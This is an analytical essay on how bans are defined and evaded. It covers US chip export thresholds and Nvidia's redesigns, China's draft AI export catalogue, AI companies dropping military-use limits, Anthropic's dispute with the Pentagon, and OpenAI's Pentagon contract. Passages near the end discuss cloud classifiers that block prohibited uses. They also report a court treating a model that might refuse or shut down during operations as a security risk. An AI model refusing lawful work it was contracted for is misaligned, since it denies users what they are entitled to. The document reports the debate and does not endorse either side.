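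The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, introduced the limits and required officials to review most licence applications with a "presumption of denial". Officials could still grant licences, but this presumption made the rule work much like a ban for a time.

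### The 2022 limits and the A800

The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it met two conditions. One was a processing score of at least 4,800, which the bureau calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The score includes length because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. In the rule's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

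The other condition set a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips, not counting transfers to and from ordinary working memory. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave those chips waiting for data from each other.

Nvidia's A100, first sold in 2020, narrowly met both conditions. Its published figures were 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which multiply to 4,992, and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. In early 2023 it announced a version of its newer and much faster H100 that also had a slower link.

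| Chip | Processing (limit 4,800) | Link speed in GB/s (limit 600) | Above both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No |

Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence under this rule because the chip's links were slow enough, even though its processing power was more than three times the limit. The drafters had foreseen that a company might sell a full-speed chip with a software lock that the buyer could remove, so the limits covered any chip "programmable to have" the restricted link speed. Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

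The H800's slower links were a handicap, but engineers could reduce it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software written to keep the chips calculating while data moved between them. Under Buell's test, a law fails if the new activity undermines its aims as much as the old one did. By that standard, the H800 came close to defeating the 2022 rule.

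### What the bureau changed in 2023

The bureau's revision a year later, also called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped link speed, the condition that the A800 and H800 had been built to avoid. The processing limit stayed at 4,800 and was now enough by itself to restrict a chip, so both products needed licences. In a passage quoted by Export Compliance Daily, the bureau explained that chips below the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

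The processing figure was renamed total processing performance. To calculate it, an exporter doubles the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions, because each step is two operations, then multiplies by the bit length. Makers' advertised figures usually count the multiplication and the addition separately already, so the result is generally the same as under the 2022 method.

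If the rule had limited only total processing performance, a company could have sold several small chips in place of one large one. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prevented this by adding a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a maker can't lower the density by attaching cheap silicon made with older, planar ones.

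Suppose a company cut the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would score 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, but would have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19. The revised rule restricts any data-centre chip that scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92, so all four would need a licence. Cutting the design into ten would lower each chip's score to 1,582, which is outside the rule, but the buyer would have to connect all ten to match one H100.

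### The H20, worked through

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, went on sale in 2024. Nvidia gave its speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 74 trillion multiply-and-add steps:

- **Total processing performance:** 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368.
- **Performance density:** the H20 used a cut-down version of the H100's silicon, whose area Nvidia gives as 814 square millimetres, and 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9.

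The revised rule had four tests for data-centre chips, and a chip that met any one of them was controlled. The last two tests defined a lower tier, for which exporters could sometimes notify the government instead of applying for a licence.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Why the H20 passed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Scored 2,368 |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Density of 2.9 |
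| 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 | Scored 32 points too few |
| 1,600 up to 4,800 | 3.2 up to 5.92 | Density of 2.9 |

The H20 was about 1 per cent below the 2,400 limit, which is hard to explain unless it was designed to fit. Its density was low because it used a very large piece of silicon and left much of the capacity idle. An engineer trying to make a good chip cheaply would not do that, so the density measure did impose a cost.

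The revised rule measured what mattered most for training, and the H20 was a much weaker training chip than the H800, with about 15 per cent of its processing power. To that extent Nvidia had done what the bureau wanted. But the rule no longer limited link speed, and the bureau had never limited memory speed, so Nvidia made both fast. The H20's links ran at 900 gigabytes per second, as fast as the H100's, and its memory was faster than the H100's. Fast memory is especially useful for running a finished model, because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters as it writes each word of an answer. From late 2024, developers also began to get better results by letting models reason at length before answering, which made running finished models more valuable.

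### Decisions about particular chips

In April 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. Officials had in effect gone back to restricting chips by link speed.

That July, Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licences. In August, President Donald Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Few sales followed, partly because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, with the government taking a 25 per cent share.

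In January 2026 the bureau put this into a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters also had to have the chips tested in the United States and keep sales to China below half of their American sales. The H200 scores about 15,800. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's main American rival, AMD, scores about 20,900 and has memory that runs at 6,000 gigabytes per second. The government had apparently set the limits to fit existing chips, unlike in 2022, when Nvidia built a chip to fit the government's limits.

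The government changed its policy without redefining the limit. A chip scoring 4,800 still needed a licence, but officials had openly become more willing to grant one. Supporters argued that selling to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology and deny Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Opponents replied that the H200 would help China train models that the original rule was meant to prevent. The government's 25% share of the proceeds also gives it an interest in approving sales, just as a fee for every film shoot gave the imaginary parks department an interest in approving shoots.

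Better thresholds don't stop smugglers, who don't need chips that score below 4,800. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, federal prosecutors described a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some of which had gone to a warehouse where workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The bureau has used other tools against smuggling. The 2023 rule extended licence requirements to many more countries because of concern that buyers there would pass chips on to China. In January 2025 the bureau added checks on who was really ordering advanced chips from manufacturers, in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and within a month it had to correct the rule's entry on chips.

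### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own numerical limits on exports of AI technology. The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Comments closed on 15 November. Until the ministries adopt a final version, exporters have to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or give a foreign party control of its owner.

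According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft restricts a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A separate condition restricts models trained on "important data", and the draft would ban exports of those trained on "core data", whatever their size.

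The word "any" prevents developers from avoiding the rule by staying just under one limit, as worked for the A800. A developer that stops at 1.9 trillion parameters still has to stay under the compute limit and out of the top ten. 荣 puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters but among the world's ten best models, so the ranking test would cover it even though the parameter limit wouldn't. A ranking also doesn't go out of date as a fixed number does. But it depends on who does the ranking, and a company's obligations could change overnight because a competitor released a better model.

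The draft limits for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) look easier to design around. One would restrict technology that coordinates at least 60 agents at once, if the agents also meet targets for speed and consistency. A company could avoid this limit by capping its product at 59 agents. It could also dispute the consistency score, which, unlike the agent count, depends on the tasks the tester chooses.

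The exemptions matter more than any of these figures. The ministries' announcement excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes. The ministry's spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua (2026) that exporters would get automatic licences for future open releases almost as soon as they filed. Running a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export, but letting the customer use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to a model) would not.

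The controls exclude API access because China wants to control the movement of technology out of the country, and a foreign company that sends requests to a model in China gets answers but not a copy of the model. The allowance for open release is harder to reconcile with that aim, because publishing a model's parameters gives every foreign competitor a copy. 荣 expects this allowance to let the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, both above 2 trillion parameters, escape any real restriction, along with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. ERNIE 5.0, which is also above the limit but closed, would not escape restriction.

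The ministries wrote the exemption into the first public draft and say they want to encourage open release, so this isn't erosion. But the exemption means the catalogue restricts private transfers much more than public ones. The 2025 sale of Manus, a Chinese-developed agent company, to Meta was one such private transfer. Manus had moved to Singapore before the sale, which China blocked in April 2026. An automatic licence also gives the ministries a record of each release and a procedure they could later tighten.

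### Certainty and its price

A numerical limit lets a company find out what the law requires without asking anyone. The 2022 rule required exporters to use the highest speed "the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure", so an official could check a chip's processing power with a data sheet and a calculator. Chinese officials want the same benefit. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, says clear figures spare companies from guessing what regulators want. It reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and completed their releases within a week.

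The calculation isn't always simple. One company complained to the bureau that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation anyway. Still, a numerical limit is less open to interpretation than a term like "significant delay", because two engineers who calculate a chip's total processing performance should get the same answer.

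The drawback of a numerical limit is that designers know exactly what to build to stay within it. Nvidia took about a month to announce a product that fitted the 2022 limits, and the bureau took a year to respond. The H20 was on the market within months of the 2023 revision, and the government took a year and a half to restrict it. These delays helped buyers. The bureau defended bringing in the 2022 rule quickly by saying that a six-month wait would have let Chinese companies stockpile equipment. By the same reasoning, a year of lawful A800 and H800 sales gave them time to stockpile chips.

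Fixed limits also go out of date, and can become either too broad or too weak. As chips improve, a limit of 4,800 covers a growing number of ordinary products. By late 2023 it covered Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, and Nvidia soon made a slightly slower version for China. Better software also lets developers do more with a chip below the limit, or train a given model with less computation. Compute caps in proposed AI treaties would have the same problem. China's commerce ministry has promised, in answers carried by Phoenix New Media (2026), to remove technologies from its catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Lawyers who helped draft the catalogue told 玉渊谭天 that some of the AI entries had already changed in the few months since the first draft.

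A government can respond faster if it gives up some certainty. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it still enabled AI, she would control it the next day. The government carried out that threat with the April 2025 letter, 16 months later and under a different president. Nvidia, which had designed the H20 to comply with the published limits, took a $4.5 billion charge on chips and orders it could no longer use.

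## AI companies' limits on military use and the meaning of "lawful"

Governments wrote all the bans described so far, but some AI companies have also limited how armed forces may use their models. A company can drop such a limit without asking voters, a parliament or another country.

### Two limits that companies deleted

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then published a shorter policy that told users not to harm themselves or others. It gave "develop or use weapons" as an example but dropped the ban on military work. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer, and it was journalists who pointed out that the military ban was gone.

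OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said some national security work suited its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency. An executive added that many people had read the old wording as a blanket prohibition that ruled out useful projects. That complaint was reasonable, since a ban on "military" use could cover software for an army hospital. But it is easier to agree on whether a customer is an army than on whether a particular use harms others. In December 2024, OpenAI announced it would work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

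Google published its limits in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It promised not to pursue weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In February 2025 it removed both promises. The new principles include "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

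The 2018 wording already allowed a lot of military work, because the principal purpose of a general-purpose model or a cloud service isn't to cause injury. But it ruled out building weapons. The new wording allows them if somebody considers the oversight appropriate.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept its limits and ended up in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

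In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways existing law had not anticipated. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. The weapons limit might therefore expire as models improve, while the surveillance limit would not.

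On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential. According to The Atlantic, the talks broke down because the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

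### Who should decide what is lawful?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His language was overheated, but the principle behind it is serious. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. An army would also struggle to operate if every supplier of radios, fuel and software set its own rules about acceptable missions.

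Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. He objected that a ship's crew facing a missile attack could hardly wait for that call. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

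The usual answer to the charge that companies are exercising a veto is that a company can decline to sell something. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. Under a contract for "all lawful uses", the department's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may never review their answer, so it is misleading to say that such a contract leaves the decision to voters. The lawyers have the same conflict of interest as the imaginary parks department, or the Reagan administration when it reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow its own tests.

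Anthropic's limits had a different weakness because their key terms were vague. Administration officials complained of a large grey area. It is unclear how many people an agency has to watch before surveillance becomes "mass", or whether software that matches millions of faces to find one fugitive has watched one person or millions. Anthropic also used "lethal autonomous warfare" and "fully autonomous weapons" for what was apparently the same limit. In a public statement, Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. This definition helps, but under it a soldier who approves a hundred suggested targets in ten minutes still counts as a human in the loop.

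Claude was reportedly used in this grey area to propose targets for the American campaign in Iran, through a system run by Palantir (Washington Post, cited in Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Anthropic's limits allowed this as long as people made the final decision. Better definitions would have answered part of the Pentagon's complaint but probably wouldn't have saved the deal, because the Pentagon objected to any restriction beyond the law.

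### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws. One, Section 3252, lets him exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 because it was worried about attacks through a globalized technology industry. The government redefined the law's scope by applying it to an American company over its terms of service.

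On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the designation. She found that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticizing official policy. The Pentagon's four-page justification had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that the company could not see, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

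The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, defines the risk as sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington and lost 2–1 on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found the designation reasonable and denied that it was retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

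On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not done so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Meanwhile, the second designation stands. Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, so neither settles whether the law allows the surveillance or weapons that worried Anthropic.

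### The contract OpenAI signed

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. The first two sound like Anthropic's limits, but the published contract language is quite different. It allows "all lawful purposes" and defines the exceptions mainly by referring to existing law and policy.

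| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract after its March amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
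| Control after delivery | Anthropic can't see or stop what the Pentagon does | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared staff |

Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, argues that Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits differ mainly in who interprets them. Anthropic wanted prohibitions it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits whose meaning depends on legal authorities the Pentagon interprets.

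### Purchased data

Americans' phones constantly send their location to apps, and some of this data ends up with brokers, who sell it. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it didn't think it needed a warrant to buy such data from a broker. An agency that takes this view can lawfully buy the movements of millions of people. Until recently it would have needed a huge number of analysts to turn this data into a file on each person, but a language model could now do much of that work.

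OpenAI's first version of the contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", consistent with the legal authorities it listed. A government lawyer could have argued that information anyone can buy isn't private, or that monitoring under an internal guideline isn't unconstrained.

A limit tied to the law also changes when the law does. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never passed it. If it became law, a contract for "all lawful uses" would immediately become stricter. A new legal opinion from the Justice Department could loosen the contract just as quickly, without either company having to sign anything.

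OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes can't weaken it. If the full contract does this, it protects against a future government that loosens the rules. But it also preserves the gaps that existed at signing, including the one for purchased data, and a government can reinterpret a law without changing its text. Tillipman adds that outsiders can't judge how this provision would work without seeing the whole agreement.

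### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The contract's limit on weapons depends heavily on the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, though many of them need approval from three senior officials before development and again before deployment. People often wrongly describe the directive as requiring a human to approve every strike.

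The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for carrying the phrase over from the 2012 version without clarifying it. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States said that the appropriate level varied between weapons and that human judgment did not require manual control. If a commander sent twenty drones to destroy any tanks they found within a five-kilometre square over the next hour, the drones would select the targets. The Pentagon could still decide that the commander had exercised an appropriate level of judgment by choosing the place, the time and the kind of target.

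OpenAI's contract bars the use of its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". If the directive requires human judgment and the government says that judgment is not control, the directive may never trigger this limit. OpenAI could argue that the two phrases obviously mean the same thing here, but the 2018 paper would be evidence against that.

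The review process has exemptions too. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles don't need senior approval, which is sensible because people react too slowly. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". The publication was told in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Congress has since required the department to notify it of each waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

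The directive may also change. In a memorandum of June 2026, the president told the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). OpenAI's contract cites the version of 25 January 2023 in a testing requirement, which gives the company some protection, but the contract's limit on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date.

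Congress could fix the meaning more firmly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. An inspector could check for those features without deciding what "appropriate" means. The Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself, but it would need Congress to change these requirements.

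### The word "intentionally"

Users and some OpenAI employees immediately criticized the company's deal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had been rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported at the time that the two sides had not formally signed it.

The new language prohibits using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. According to a second sentence, the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

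The amendment improved the contract by explicitly mentioning purchased data, so the department can no longer easily argue that such data falls outside the limit. But Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could nullify the prohibition, because compliance may depend on how officials describe a use rather than on what the system does.

Suppose an analyst looking for foreign spies has the model search purchased phone records for everyone who visited a certain embassy in Washington. The model returns 4,000 names with home addresses and daily routines, and 3,900 of them are Americans. Because the analyst meant to find foreign spies, the department could call the 3,900 files incidental. If the analyst then looks up one of those Americans by name, that seems deliberate, but the department could say it was only consulting information it already had.

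This kind of argument has a history in American intelligence law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act prohibits the government from intentionally targeting Americans. Agencies have still collected large numbers of Americans' messages with foreign targets, and have later searched those messages for particular Americans. The blinding laser protocol has a similar weakness because it excuses blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of a lawful use.

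The word is there because a model that reads foreign intelligence will inevitably come across information about some Americans, and a contract that made every such case a breach would be unworkable. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results or requiring special procedures for such results. Under the second approach, the embassy search could go ahead, but the department would have to hide the Americans' names and get approval before revealing any of them.

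### Safeguards in place of words

OpenAI's strongest argument is that contract wording matters less than who runs the model. The Pentagon reaches OpenAI's models only through the cloud, where the company can run classifiers, programs that can detect and block prohibited requests. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. It criticizes other companies for relying mainly on usage policies, and Anthropic indeed had no way of knowing whether the Pentagon was respecting its terms. Tillipman agrees that technical controls may offer the most meaningful protection, because they can stop a prohibited use as it happens. A contract dispute might take years, and a vendor that wins may only get money.

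However, a request may not contain enough information for a classifier to determine what the answer is for, whether an analyst has a warrant, or whether a list of phone numbers belongs to suspects or protesters. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't provide. That is probably true of a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. But where the link works, a model in the cloud could choose targets and send their coordinates to a weapon.

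The Pentagon may not tolerate these safeguards for long. In his January memo, Hegseth told the department to use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which seems to cover filters as well as contract terms. If a filter blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful, the published wording doesn't make clear which side prevails. Altman told employees he hoped good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". The appeals court's reasoning makes his position harder, because the majority treated a model that might refuse or shut down during an operation as a security risk. OpenAI says it keeps more technical control over its models than Anthropic ever had over Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so the same reasoning could one day apply to OpenAI.

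### The promise to pause

In February 2026, the same month it resisted the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safety measures in place. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk.

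Anthropic argued that if it stopped while its competitors continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that model testing had not produced the clear thresholds it had hoped for, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a line. Governments had not set rules for all developers either.

Critics replied that Anthropic knew about its competitors in 2023, and that a promise to pause is only worth something when the company has something to lose by pausing. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worried that without firm thresholds danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that triggers an alarm. His concern is close to Schelling's argument for "no gas" over "some gas". In November 2026, the organizers of a Center for AI Safety statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company"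 cited the dropped commitment among their reasons.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is plausible, but its competitors could make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The old promise was also weaker than it sounded, since Anthropic itself judged whether its safety measures were adequate. It could have kept the wording and quietly lowered its standard, so changing the text in public has some merit. But Anthropic only had to publish a new version, whereas Finland and Lithuania had to give six months' notice before leaving the mine ban, which gave other governments time to object.

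## Which definitions held, and what else explains it

Anthropic could rewrite its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had a say in what the promise meant. The other bans differ widely in how much say outsiders have over their meaning and in how they define what they forbid.

| Ban | Kind of definition | Who pushed, and how | What happened | Who had the last word on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
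| Hague gas declaration | Design-intent test, for projectiles only | Germany, with cylinders and mixed shells | Gas became routine | Each government |
| Geneva Protocol, on tear gas | Effects test, in two texts that differ | Britain and the United States, by reading "other gases" narrowly | Dispute lasted until 1993 | Each government |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose test backed by lists | Syria, with an unlisted chemical; Russia, by treating the lists as the ban | Definition held, attacks continued | Member states together |
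| Its law-enforcement exception | Purpose test | Russia, by stretching the exemption | Members narrowed it after 19 years; Russia disagrees | Member states, by vote |
| Blinding laser protocol | Design-intent test | US Army lawyers, by calling blinding a by-product | Pentagon cancelled the weapon | Each government |
| Mine ban | Close to an effects test | United States, by seeking exemptions; Ukraine, by "suspending" the treaty | Members refused both; five states withdrew | Member states together |
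| Cluster munitions ban | Design-intent test with numerical thresholds | Some American allies, by reading "assist" narrowly | Dispute continues; Lithuania withdrew | Each government |
| Nuclear explosives | Effects test | India, outside the treaty, with a "peaceful" label | Exporters tightened their contracts | Exporting governments, in practice |
| ABM Treaty | Effects test | Reagan administration, by redefinition | Tests kept to the old reading; Bush later withdrew | The president, checked by Congress |
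| EU ban on live facial recognition | Effects test, limited by time, place and purpose | Italy, by delaying the search | Revised decree is in force | EU Court of Justice |
| San Francisco and New Orleans | Capability test | Police, through other agencies and a private camera network | Searches continued elsewhere | City councils, by amendment |
| Chip export controls | Numerical threshold | Nvidia, by design-around | Officials tightened the limits, then eased licensing | Commerce Department |
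| Google's and OpenAI's early military limits | Purpose test | The companies themselves | The companies deleted them | The companies |
| Anthropic's two limits | Purpose test | Pentagon, by demanding "all lawful uses" | Anthropic refused and lost the work | The two sides never agreed |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract | Purpose test tied to existing law | No known attempt yet | Too early to tell | Largely the Pentagon's lawyers |

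### Purpose, lists and design intent

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that a definition based on purpose lasts longer than a list. Chlorine was never on the convention's schedules, and the agent that poisoned Alexei Navalny fell just outside entries that had taken effect only weeks earlier, but both counted as chemical weapons because the convention also defines them by purpose.

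Nuclear explosives are evidence against the claim. India's suppliers had relied on a condition that its purpose be "peaceful", and India said that its explosion was peaceful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided that argument by banning the device, whatever its purpose. A list can also be the firmest part of a definition. The ABM Treaty named interceptor missiles, and even Paul Nitze, who endorsed the broad reading, accepted that the treaty still covered them.

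Purpose tests probably work best when an inspector can check the owner's stated purpose. An inspector can do this for a waterworks that keeps chlorine, but not for a nuclear device meant to dig a harbour.

A weapon's maker can easily satisfy a design-intent test, because the maker writes the documents that state the weapon's purpose. US Army lawyers had called their laser's effect on people "ancillary" before delegates met in Vienna. Yet no army is known to have used that wording to field a blinding weapon, and Scharre and Lamberth recommend this kind of definition for new technologies. They argue that governments can't foresee the technical details of weapons that don't exist yet, so a ban on what a weapon is meant to do is more likely to last. A later version of their survey, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the laser protocol doesn't mention a laser's power or any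 other technical characteristic.

That is an advantage, since a power limit written in 1995 might well have needed as much revision as the chip limits did. But the example is a single treaty about a weapon that few commanders badly wanted. The mine ban also avoids technical limits, but it relies less on the maker's word because an engineer can test what sets off a fuse.

### Lines through the middle of one activity

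Governments have often tried to allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Lamberth and Scharre recount that Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. In the summer of 1940, Britain and Germany were still limiting their bombing to military targets when German aircraft flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both countries abandoned the limit.

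Complete bans have generally held up better than bans on only part of an activity. Under a partial ban, police and armies already have equipment that can do the forbidden part, as Italy had at its stadium gates, so they need little more than a new argument to start using it for that.

The Claymore mine is a good counterexample. The mine ban allows it when a person fires it with a switch and forbids it when a tripwire sets it off, yet none of the five governments that wanted mines back tried to blur that distinction. The rule separates two uses of the same weapon, but it also matches a difference in harm, because nobody chooses who a tripwire kills. By contrast, delaying facial recognition at a stadium by half an hour makes little difference to the people whose faces are in the database.

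Scharre and Lamberth offer another explanation, which is that the bans are stronger because they appear simple. States that join the mine and cluster munition treaties promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapons, and the complicated exceptions are left to the definitions. Total bans can still come under pressure. San Francisco's ordinance didn't distinguish between live and later searches, which left police no such distinction to exploit, so officers asked other forces to search for them.

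### Numbers

The chip controls support the claim that numerical limits hold only if someone can revise them quickly, since Nvidia redesigned its chips much faster than officials revised the limits. Better software can also weaken a fixed limit quickly. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If that pace applied to other models, then three years after a model was trained exactly at a compute limit, a developer could match it with one-sixteenth of the computation.

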